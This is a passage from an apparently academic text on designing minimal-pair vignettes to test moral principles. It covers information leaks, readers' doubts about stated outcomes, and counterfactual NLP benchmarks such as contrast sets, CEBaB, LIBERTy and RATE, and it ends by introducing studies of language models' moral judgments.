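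The edit changes the relationship, but it may also change readers' other beliefs about the case. They may think you have a duty to look after your child but not the stranger. They may assume you know how ill your child is, whereas you can only guess about a stranger. They may expect the clerk to believe a parent more readily, and they will probably picture a younger patient.

If the principle is about people's own children, the duty is part of the feature, since having such duties is a large part of what it means to be a parent. The other beliefs are leaks, because a parent can be wrong about an illness, a clerk can be suspicious of a parent, and the child may be an adult. Under a differently worded principle, the same beliefs fall into different categories.

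| Principle | Parental duty | Knowledge of the illness | Chance that the lie works |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may lie to protect their own children | Part of the feature | Leak | Leak |
| People may lie to protect anyone they love | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| People may lie when they are well placed to help | Leak | Part of the feature | Part of the feature |

Neither the story nor the verdicts determine which row applies. A principle such as "Close relationships justify some lies" is too vague to settle it, so the experimenter has to choose a more exact wording before she writes the edit. She should also do so before she sees the verdicts, because otherwise she could rescue almost any principle by deciding afterwards that an inconvenient belief was a leak.

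Some of these leaks are easy to fix by having both versions give the patient's age and say that a nurse has explained how serious the illness is. An accident is harder to arrange than in the story of the president. The agent could be a hospital volunteer who draws a patient's file at random and gets either his daughter's or another girl's. Readers would then have no reason to think that he went looking for a chance to lie. But the draw assigns only the file, so he would still know his daughter better than the other girl. Dafoe and colleagues met a similar limit with race, since it is hard to imagine an accident that would assign someone a race without affecting the rest of their background.

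A leaky pair can still be useful for predicting verdicts on ordinary cases. Parents usually do know more about their own children than about strangers, so someone who only wants to make such predictions may prefer an estimate that includes the effect of that knowledge. But the leak is a problem for the claim that the relationship itself changes the verdict.

### Stated outcomes that readers doubt

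Trolley stories present their outcomes as certain. If you push the man, he dies and the five live. A reader may refuse to push because they doubt that one man's body would stop a trolley, though researchers often take the refusal as an objection to the act. According to Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem*, about 5% of participants in one study from a 2009 trolley paper, and 12% in another, said they were unable to take the description seriously.

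Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, measured such doubts with two stories. In the car dilemma, a truck driver can swerve into a bystander or hit a car with five people in it. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent man off a cliff. Participants read one of the stories, chose the morally better action and estimated how likely each outcome was. In the first study, with 112 people, 82% preferred killing the one person in the car dilemma, and 47% in the hostage dilemma.

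The first study's stories stated only who would die. In the second study, which had 401 participants, the stories also stated who would not die, so every outcome in the table below should have a probability of 100%. The table shows participants' average probability estimates, as implied by the published regression coefficients.

| Outcome stated in the story | Car | Hostage |
|---|---|---|
| If you kill the one person, that person dies | 80% | 86% |
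| If you kill the one person, the five survive | 74% | 40% |
| If you do nothing, the five die | 74% | 68% |
| If you do nothing, the one person survives | 62% | 40% |

Few readers seem to have trusted the gangster to keep his word, which greatly changes the choice they faced. By these averages, killing one person in the car dilemma leaves 5 × 0.74 + 0.20 = 3.9 expected survivors, and doing nothing leaves 5 × 0.26 + 0.62 = 1.9. In the hostage dilemma the figures are 2.1 and 2.0, so pushing the man off the cliff would save almost nobody on balance. Someone who cared only about the number of survivors could therefore approve of killing in the car dilemma but not in the hostage dilemma.

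Shou and Song calculated expected values and reached a different conclusion. They report that almost all participants expected more good from killing, even those who rejected it, and infer that beliefs about outcomes can't fully explain the choices. But the formula printed in the paper subtracts the chance that people survive when the story says they will die, whereas a count of survivors would add it. The formula therefore makes killing look better than a plain count would, especially in the hostage dilemma.

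The two studies also gave different results when Shou and Song adjusted for all four beliefs. The type of dilemma still predicted people's choices in the first study (*p* = 0.002) but not significantly in the second (*p* = 0.099). Shou and Song suggest that the beliefs may have accounted for much of the difference in verdicts.

Odds ratios measure this better than a change in significance does. Among people in the second study who had only the two original options, 73% preferred killing in the car dilemma and 41% in the hostage dilemma, so the odds of preferring it were 3.9 times as high in the car dilemma. If the analysis coded the dilemmas as +1 and −1, as another regression in the paper does, adjusting for the beliefs reduces this ratio to about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.2. The beliefs could therefore account for all of the difference or only a modest part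 of it. In the first study, the same conversion gives a ratio of about 5 before the adjustment and 7.5 after it, so the beliefs explain none of the difference there. These comparisons are rough, because an odds ratio can rise when an analysis includes more predictors.

People who had rejected the killing might also have given pessimistic estimates to justify themselves. To check, Shou and Song asked some participants for the estimates before the choice. They offered others a third option in which nobody died, and about nine in ten took it. These people had little reason to defend either original option, but their estimates were similar.

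In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) extended the work to 18 dilemmas from earlier research and again found that people's beliefs about outcomes predicted their choices. In a second study, people were less willing to kill the one person when they read that the outcomes "will" happen than when they read that the probability was 100%. Readers seem to doubt an outcome less when they are given a precise number.

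Shou and colleagues warn that such doubts may confound comparisons between dilemmas that involve personal force and those that don't. The risk is greatest when the two stories have different plots, as the car and hostage dilemmas do. It is smaller in closer pairs, such as Greene and colleagues' pole and trapdoor versions of the footbridge case, although readers could still think the push is more likely to fail than the trapdoor.

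A 2018 paper by Ryazanov and others also studied the probabilities people assume in place of the stated ones. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, cites it and Shou and Song's paper as evidence that people often replace a stated certainty with a lower estimate of their own. In its other experiments, participants were about evenly split over killing one person to save two, but most confidently favoured killing one to save a hundred. When a story gave explicit risks, the answers followed the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost. A reader who assumes a rescue is half as likely as stated may therefore judge it much like a rescue of half as many people.

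Doubt could also affect verdicts in other ways. Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore found that people were less willing to sacrifice one person when the outcomes "might" happen than when they "will". *Beyond Trolleyology*, an article on a model of how people respond to moral dilemmas, lists three possible reasons: people may discount uncertain benefits, rely more on rules when they are unsure, or worry more about possible losses.

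### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

Even a pair whose edit changes only the feature it names is just one of many that could test the same principle. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, examined how much the choice of materials matters. They took five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit attitudes, each supported by one unpublished study. Fifteen teams designed new studies to test them, with up to 13 teams per hypothesis. The teams did not see each other's materials or the original methods. They received each hypothesis as an open question, so they didn't know which answer the original study had supported.

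More than 15,000 people, in two separate samples, then took part in randomly assigned versions of the studies. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest spread, the estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. Together, the results supported only two of the five hypotheses.

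Participants from the same pool were assigned to the designs at random, so differences between populations can't explain the spread. Differences in the teams' skill accounted for practically none of it. But the designs differed in much more than the edit. Teams chose their own questions and tasks, and one hypothesis, that people admit to having automatic prejudices, involved no edit at all. Results from pairs written to a common template would probably vary less, though results also varied widely across the studies of means and side effects that Feltz and May combined.

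A little statistics shows why more judges can't make up for having too few pairs. Suppose the true effect of an edit differs between pairs with a standard deviation of *τ*, ratings have a standard deviation of *σ*, and *n* separate judges read each version. The standard error of the average effect over *J* pairs is

√((*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*n*) / *J*).

Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. If the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, one pair in four has an effect in the wrong direction, however many judges read it. With nine pairs, the chance that the average effect is in the wrong direction falls to about 2%.

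The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they may not be if one person wrote them all. An author who thinks of children as helpless may make the child helpless in every story, and averaging her pairs would not remove the leak. Landy and colleagues mention a similar bias among researchers, who tend to write simple, emotional scenarios if they think moral judgment is intuitive and complicated ones if they think it depends on reasoning. Several authors who don't know the expected result are less likely to share habits. A language model that writes every pair should count as one author, even if its edits contain no errors.

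### Checking a pair

Before relying on a pair, experimenters can run a *manipulation check*, which asks readers about the target feature. Suppose 70% of readers of the means version think the agent intended the death, compared with 30% of readers of the side-effect version. If the edit moves no one's belief in the opposite direction, it changed the belief of 40% of readers. If it also affects verdicts only through this belief, a 12-point difference in verdicts implies an effect of 12 / 0.40 = 30 points among those readers. Dafoe and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate the effect of believing that a country is a democracy. In a working paper, Li and Gulotty find that accounting for such changes in belief can connect survey experiments more closely to the theories they test.

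A manipulation check can show that readers missed or misunderstood an edit, in which case an unchanged verdict is little evidence about the principle. The check can't detect a leak, because readers can still pass it when the edit changes other beliefs along with the intended one.

To find leaks, the experimenter has to ask readers about other beliefs, as Dafoe and colleagues did with their ten questions. The best candidates are beliefs outside the feature that the edit could plausibly change and that could affect the verdict. In the hospital story, she could ask how ill the patient is and how likely the clerk is to believe the lie. This detects only the leaks she has thought of. With few readers it can also miss a sizeable leak, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence unless the confidence interval excludes differences large enough to matter. Asking before the verdict may draw attention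 to a belief, and asking afterwards may lead readers to give answers that justify their verdicts. She can avoid both problems by asking a separate group who give no verdicts.

Blind comparison can find leaks that nobody expected. People who don't know the hypothesis read both versions and list every difference they notice in the characters, the situation and the likely outcome. Such a reader might well have objected to the loop case that described a man as a heavy object. But people who see both versions may notice differences that would never occur to someone who reads only one, and they may miss inferences they make without realising it. Cushman and colleagues' participants often couldn't explain their own ratings even with both stories in front of them.

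A *placebo edit* tests the verdict instead of the beliefs. The experimenter makes a change of similar size that should be morally irrelevant, such as replacing "a stranger" with "a man in the queue". If verdicts change about as much as they do when the patient becomes your child, the original result may reflect little more than rewording. This is a particular concern with language models, whose verdicts can change when a vignette is merely rephrased. The experimenter also needs to know the noise floor to tell an effect of rewording from ordinary inconsistency. A placebo edit won't reveal a leak that comes from the target edit. For example, "your child" suggests that you know the patient's medical history, which "a man in the queue" doesn't. If the placebo does change the verdict, it may have its own leak.

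When a check finds that an edit also changed another belief, adjusting for that belief statistically can remove part of the effect under test. Suppose 40% of readers permit the lie for a stranger and 70% permit it for your child, and 20 of the 30 points arise because readers think that parents have a duty to their children. Adjusting for belief in that duty leaves 10 points, which is a reasonable estimate if the principle is about protecting anyone you love, but leaves out two-thirds of the effect if the principle is about people's own children.

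Adjustment can mislead even when the belief is clearly a leak, because nobody assigned the belief at random. Readers who hate lying may doubt that the lie will work and also refuse to permit it, without the doubt causing the refusal. The same problem affects Shou and Song's adjusted results. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes handling such intermediate beliefs in the experiment's design, by giving some readers the relevant information and withholding it from others. For example, half of the readers of each version of the hospital story could be told that the clerk will certainly believe the lie. If the gap between stranger and child is 30 points without this sentence and 22 with it, beliefs about success probably contributed about 8 points. That conclusion requires readers to accept the added sentence and infer nothing else from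 it, so the sentence must also meet information equivalence.

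## Counterfactual test sets in natural-language processing

Computer scientists encountered the problem of rival features when programs that scored well on language tests failed on slightly different sentences. One common test is *natural language inference*, in which a program decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, hypotheses with the words "sleeping", "tv" or "cat" almost never follow from their premises. A program can exploit this by looking for those words instead of comparing the two sentences.

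Suppose the premise is "A woman is watching a film" and the hypothesis is "The woman is sleeping". A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" gets this right. If 90% of the hypotheses with that word are contradictions, it gets 90% of them right, and it does just as well on held-out pairs because they come from the same collection. An expert then changes the premise to "A woman is snoring on the sofa". The hypothesis now follows from the premise, but it still contains "sleeping", so the program wrongly answers "contradiction" again.

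### Edits that change the right answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of edit into a general method. Experts take an example from an existing test and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. The experts write the edits without looking at any program's answers, so the test doesn't target one program's quirks.

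They built contrast sets for ten existing tests and ran a strong program on each. Besides ordinary accuracy, they measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which the program gets every version right, including the original. Six of the ten are below. Their scoring rules differ, so the rows are not comparable.

| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
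| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Models scored lower on the edited versions of all ten tests, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the edited versions were simply harder, researchers who had not written the edits answered a sample from four of the tests. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

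The fifth row of the table is the clearest example of a program ignoring the edited words. The last phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". There were 150 such pairs. If both scores in the row describe the same pairs, the program got exactly one version right in 64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3 = 76.1% of them, which is what happens when a program attaches the phrase to the same word both times. Gardner and colleagues similarly conclude that the program has a fixed bias toward one of the words and rarely changes its choice because of what the phrase contains.

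Failing a contrast set shows that a program doesn't follow the intended rule. Passing is weaker evidence, because nobody can write every small variation of a sentence, and the program may fail on one that the experts who wrote the set left out. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Similarly, a few minimal pairs can refute an induced moral principle but cannot confirm it for every case.

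### Training on edited examples

If edited examples expose a model's reliance on cues, training on those examples might remove it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this with natural language inference in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They used about 1,670 original pairs and versions of them with either the premise or the hypothesis revised to change the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after different kinds of training.

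| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

When the training set is held at 8,300 pairs, including revised pairs lowers the score on original pairs by 4.3 points and raises the score on revised premises by 20. Even training on 500,000 original pairs doesn't match that 20-point gain, although it produces the best score on revised hypotheses.

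A small neural network that read only the hypotheses got 69% right on SNLI's test, where guessing among three answers would give about a third. When Kaushik and colleagues retrained it on the originals and revisions together, its accuracy fell to 44%. A hypothesis now appeared with different premises that called for different answers, so its words alone were little help in predicting the answer.

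These gains may partly reflect the editors' habits, which a program could have learned along with the task because the revisions used for testing came from the same project as those used for training. Small edits also tend to resemble one another. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticize most methods for making simplistic changes. They generated looser versions of film reviews and similar texts that change more of the wording. Classifiers trained on these versions improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings did better than classifiers trained on hand-written edits.

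Looser rewriting gives a program more variety to learn from, but it also gives a judge more reasons to change a verdict. A test of a moral principle therefore needs varied pairs, with only small differences between the two vignettes in each pair.

### Measuring influence without an answer key

Contrast sets depend on an agreed answer for each example. Experts can agree on which word a phrase belongs to, but they have no reference answer for whether it is permissible to lie to a hospital clerk. For many moral cases, a researcher can measure only whether an edit changes the judge's output. This measures the edit's influence, which differs from the judge's correctness even when a correct answer exists. If an edit moves a program from one wrong answer to another, the program gets both examples wrong, but the edit still influenced it.

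Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, give a precise definition of influence. They use "concept" for a high-level feature of a text, such as whether a review praises the food. Let *f*(*x*) be the judge's output for text *x*, let *C* be the concept and let *u* be the situation behind the text, such as one diner's evening at a restaurant. The *individual causal concept effect* of changing *C* to *c*′ is

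E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′), *U* = *u*] − *f*(*x*).

The first term is the output the judge would give, on average, to texts about the same situation with only the concept set differently. Nobody can observe all those texts, so in practice researchers write one edited version, *x*′, and calculate

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*).

The *average causal concept effect*, which builds on earlier work by Yash Goyal and colleagues, is the mean of these differences over *n* pairs:

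(1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ′) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)].

Suppose a language model estimates the probability that breaking a promise is wrong, and a researcher edits three stories so that the other person was relying on the promise.

| Broken promise | Nobody relied on it | Someone relied on it | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give a lift to the airport | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| To return a ladder | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
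| To keep a secret | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The average effect is (0.30 + 0.05 − 0.05) / 3 = +0.10. If the model says "wrong" whenever the probability is above 0.5, only the first verdict changes. The *flip rate*, the share of cases where an edit changes the verdict's category, is then one in three. A large effect can also leave every yes-or-no verdict unchanged, as in the landlord example, making the flip rate zero. The effects of 0.05 might just be the model's ordinary inconsistency.

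Like the average effects in factorial surveys, this average depends on which cases she includes.

### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

CEBaB was the first benchmark built on these effects. It starts from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant website OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each one as if a single aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. An edit could make that aspect good, bad or unmentioned. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating drops from four stars to two.

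The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled the aspects of each text and five gave it an overall rating. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

Since people and programs can both rate the texts, the same pairs measure the influence of each aspect on two kinds of judge. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the star rating. These are the average effects, in stars, of changing an aspect from bad to good:

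| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

They conclude that BERT captured the real effects. It put the four aspects in the right order, but its response to service was about 45% larger than people's. A researcher could compare a language model's moral verdicts with people's in the same way, without first deciding who is right.

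The published averages also show the risk of combining results from different sets of pairs. For any one review, the rating change from bad food to no mention of food, plus the change from no mention to good food, must equal the change from bad to good. In the human ratings, the two steps average 1.37 and 1.02 stars, which add up to 2.39, well above the 1.84 measured directly. The three averages come from different numbers of pairs, and so from partly different reviews, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

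Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB mainly to check *explanation methods*, which estimate how much a concept influences a program's output, usually without edited texts. CEBaB lets researchers compare each method's estimate with the measured effect. Most of the methods did worse than a simple baseline that finds a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the program's output for one review from its output for the other.

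### Edits written by language models

Crowdworkers are expensive, and a language model can rewrite a review in seconds. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to change one concept while keeping specified others fixed.

How to apply that instruction depends on which features cause which. Suppose the feature under test is a driver's drunkenness. He drank because he was at a wedding, and he drove fast because he was drunk. The wedding is a *confounder* if it also influences other parts of the story, so an editor who makes him sober should leave it in. His speed is a *mediator*, a feature through which the drinking has some of its effect. Gat and colleagues hold confounders fixed and let mediators change, unless they want to measure only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through the mediators.

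They also developed *matching*, which searches a collection for an existing text that has the desired value of the concept and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. This can be up to 1,000 times faster than writing a new text. On CEBaB, model-written edits gave strong estimates of the measured effects, and averaging over several edits or matches improved every method they tried.

Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any explanation method, which they call *order-faithfulness*. If a method ranks one change as more influential than another, the first change must actually have the larger effect, but the method doesn't have to estimate the size of either effect correctly. Suppose an analyst reports that a judge cares more about betrayal than about money lost. Her report meets the standard if editing the betrayal changes the judge's verdicts more than editing the money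 does.

They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, but methods based only on observed data can fail it. To prove the second claim, they construct another world with a hidden confounder, where the observed data look the same but the order of two effects is reversed. This is a general version of the problem with the eight trolley cases.

The first claim rests on the assumption that the expected output for an approximate counterfactual equals the expected output under a real intervention. A rewrite that regularly changes something besides the intended feature violates that assumption, so the theorem gives no assurance about a particular model's edits.

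### LIBERTy and the consequences of an edit

CEBaB has no record of what else would have been different if the food had been bad, so crowdworkers had to imagine it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this guesswork in *LIBERTy* by inventing the world that the texts describe. They specify which features influence which in a causal graph and write an equation for each feature. The language model GPT-4o then turns the resulting values into a text.

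| Dataset | Text | What the judge predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | An interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence |
| Disease detection | A forum post about symptoms | The disease |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | Weak, qualified or outstanding |

The texts average between 310 and 350 words, much longer than a typical moral vignette. To make them less repetitive, each also draws on a persona, with details such as hobbies, and on a template based on the structure of real texts or interviews.

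One of the published pairs shows how an edit spreads. James is an African American nurse in a psychiatric department. In the dataset's equations, gender (*G*) is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race (*R*) is 0 for African Americans. The department is a number from 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry:

department = round(0.5*G* + 0.4*R* + 0.4 + *e*), kept between 0 and 3.

Here *e* is a random number that stands for everything else that affects where a nurse works. To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues follow three steps that Judea Pearl set out:

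1. They keep the random numbers, persona and template from the original. Suppose James's *e* is 0.8. His department score is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry.
2. They set gender to female.
3. They recalculate whatever depends on gender. The department score is now 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the interview again from the new values.

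The equation for the nursing licence also includes gender, but James already has the lowest licence, so it stays the same. His race and age don't depend on gender, so they stay the same too.

GPT-4o always picks its most probable next word, because random variation in the writing would add differences that have nothing to do with gender. Even so, the first interview calls the nurse James while the second gives no name, and the nurse's reply to the opening question also differs. Thirteen annotators found that the texts conveyed 94.2% of the intended values overall but only 84.7% in the CV dataset. They rated the plausibility of the pairs as originals and counterfactuals at an average of 4.44 out of 5.

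### Changing a feature alone

The James example also shows why researchers have to decide what an edit should include. Before rounding, the score that determines how much violence a nurse experiences contains the term 0.5 × (gender + department). For James this is 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5. If only his gender changes, it falls to 0.5 × (0 + 2) = 1.0. If his department also changes as a result, it falls to 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5. The *direct effect* of gender is therefore −0.5 and the *total effect* is −1.0. Either edit is valid, depending on which effect researchers want to measure.

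The same choice arises with the drunk driver. Suppose a judge rates his conduct 2 out of 7 for wrongness when he is sober and drives at 50 km/h, 5 when he is drunk and drives at 50, and 6 when he is drunk and drives at 80. If drinking would have made him drive at 80, its total effect on the rating is 4 points, and its effect with speed held at 50 is 3 points. "Driving drunk is wrong even if you drive carefully" is a claim about the 3-point effect. The 4-point effect is more useful for predicting how the judge will rate real drunk drivers, who tend to drive worse.

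For most induced principles, the edit should change only the target feature, and the story should preserve information equivalence by stating consequences such as the speed. Sometimes a feature can't change alone. For example, if an edit makes a lie one that nobody believes, it also makes the lie less of a deception. The researcher then has to report a total effect and say which consequences it includes.

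Researchers also need to know what consequences a change to a vignette would have. LIBERTy specifies consequences with invented equations. No such equations exist for betrayal or cruelty, so two editors who let the consequences of a betrayal "follow naturally" could write quite different stories.

### When generated edits lose to matching

Toker and colleagues used LIBERTy to test explanation methods on five models. They measured the distance between estimated and actual effects, where 0 is perfect, and order-faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. For each pair of changes, order-faithfulness is the share of the judge's possible answers for which the method correctly identifies the change with the larger effect. Guessing would score about 0.5.

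| Method | Error, all models | Order-faithfulness, all models | Order-faithfulness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matching, using predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Matching, using general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Edits written by a language model, which had done very well on CEBaB, ranked changes no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues think CEBaB overstates how well this method works because language models and crowdworkers both edit by altering a few words. A good score on CEBaB may show only that a model edits like a person.

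LIBERTy may underrate edits written by a language model. The model that wrote them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wasn't given the equations, so it couldn't predict that changing a nurse's gender would move her from psychiatry to intensive care. Matching draws on texts from the invented world, which already contain such patterns. The low score is therefore good evidence that a language model can't predict the consequences of a change in an unfamiliar world, but weaker evidence about whether it can change one feature and leave the rest alone, which is the task in most minimal-pair tests.

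A comparison of four prompts supports the same conclusion. One told Gemini to hold confounders fixed and let mediators vary. The paper calls this prompt the best of the four and uses it throughout, but in the published scores it has lower order-faithfulness (0.54) than a prompt that told Gemini to hold every other feature fixed (0.58). The differences are small and come from the CV dataset alone. Still, telling Gemini to hold mediators fixed worked at least as well as letting them vary, even though the measured effects included those that pass through mediators.

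The winning method's lead also depends on the judge. The method finds similar texts with a DeBERTa model trained to make the same predictions as the judge. Its order-faithfulness is 0.88 when the judge is also a trained DeBERTa model, but 0.70 when the judge is GPT-4o, barely better than matching by general similarity. The advantage will probably be similarly small when a large language model gives moral verdicts.

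Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to changes in race, gender and age. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the two models not trained on the invented data, often responded less than the trained ones. The researchers suspect that the developers of these two models deliberately reduced such responses, but the lack of training could explain the difference equally well, because the models had no opportunity to learn how the features mattered in the invented world. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models.

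### Rewriting a text twice

A language model told to change one feature of a text and nothing else will still correct spelling, smooth sentences and add polite openings. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to cancel some of these side effects. The paper applies the method to reward models, which score chatbots' answers and help to train the chatbots, but it works for any judge that gives a numerical score.

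To test it, they took film reviews and added typos to those that began with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores for typos, and the first letter should not affect the score. One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6.

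Comparing the original with its rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for beginning with a vowel, all of it due to the typos. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Over the whole collection, the estimates from single rewrites got worse as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

The subtraction works because both texts have been through the rewriter. Suppose the score is the sum of a part *g*, which depends on the target feature and on anything the rewriter never alters, and a part *h*, which depends on the things it may alter, such as spelling. Write *h*₀ for the value of *h* in the original, *h*₁ after one rewrite and *h*₂ after two. For a text that starts out with the feature,

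original − first rewrite = effect + (*h*₀ − *h*₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect + (*h*₂ − *h*₁).

If the side effects have the same distribution after each rewrite, *h*₂ and *h*₁ are equal on average and the last bracket disappears. For a text that starts without the feature, the researcher subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. Reber and colleagues prove that the resulting average is correct, assuming that the side effects don't depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature and don't interact with the feature in the score.

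Both assumptions can fail in a moral case. Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes both when it adds a feature and when it removes one. Suppose a rewriter adds a sentence whenever it inserts a betrayal and deletes one whenever it removes a betrayal. If the judge is 0.4 points harsher on longer stories and betrayal has no effect on its scores, the double rewrite still compares a long story with a short one, and the measured effect of betrayal is 0.4. The same problem arises if the rewriter makes the agent sound angry each time it adds a lie.

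A different error occurs when the feature being tested interacts with writing style. For example, a judge may notice a subtle betrayal in clear prose but miss it in a rambling account. If the rewriter turns every story into clear prose, the double rewrite measures the effect of betrayal only in clear prose and gives the wrong figure for the rambling originals.

Side effects may also build up, making the second rewrite more polished than the first. If this adds *d* to the score, the estimate is too high by *d* for texts that started with the feature and too low by *d* for those that started without it. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the average. If nine in ten texts start with the feature, the average is too high by 0.8*d*. A researcher can guard against this by starting from a balanced set and reporting the two groups separately. Reber and colleagues also recommend considering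 the groups separately because removing a feature from texts that have it can have a different effect from adding it to texts that don't.

The double rewrite also provides a placebo edit without further rewriting. The original and the second rewrite have the same value of the target feature, so any difference between their scores comes from rewriting. In the film review, that difference is 2.0 points, as large as the supposed effect of the first letter. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

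On real reward models, double rewrites gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than comparing texts that had a feature with texts that didn't. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be largely an artefact of such comparisons. The true effects are not independently known, so the evidence for the smaller estimates is that the method worked in the experiments with planted cues.

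Some features don't fit the text. In one collection, GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and use only collections in which the feature consistently makes sense. A model asked to add a betrayal to a story about a parking fine would probably produce something just as odd, and a judge's response would reveal little about betrayal.

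## Minimal edits to moral cases judged by language models

Language models are convenient judges of moral cases because a researcher can present the two versions of a pair in separate sessions and repeat each one many times. The early designs took their features from psychology. In 2022, Jin, Levine and colleagues built MoralExceptQA, a set of stories about when people may break a rule such as waiting one's turn in a queue. In 2023, Nie and colleagues released MoCa, which collected stories from published psychology experiments and labelled the features that matter in each. The same year, Fränken and colleagues generated new dilemmas from templates with a small factorial design. Each story has eight versions, which combine three features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent could have avoided it, and whether the agent acts or fails to act.

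Later studies use many more cases or repetitions. Some also measure how often a model's verdicts change when nothing morally important has changed.

### Three reasons to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a collection of dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice from an existing one, MoralChoice. Each MoralChoice dilemma offers two actions, and they kept the dilemmas in which exactly one action breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive". GPT-4o then wrote up to three edited versions of each dilemma, each meant to make breaking the rule more attractive. After a manual review, 302 dilemmas remained.

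In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The table shows how each kind of edit changes this dilemma. The unedited dilemmas average 36 words.

| Edit | Change to the hostage story | Edited stories | Average length | Average shift in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 | 46 words | +8 points |
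| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' terrified screams | 138 | 49 words | +11 points |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 178 | 38 words | +12 points |

Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, ten for each combination of three question wordings and two orders of the actions. Sauter and Schirmer calculated how often a model chose to break the rule in each version, then subtracted the rate for the unedited story from the rate for the edited one. The average of this difference over stories is an average marginal component effect. They tested the models in November 2025. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the oldest was Llama 2.

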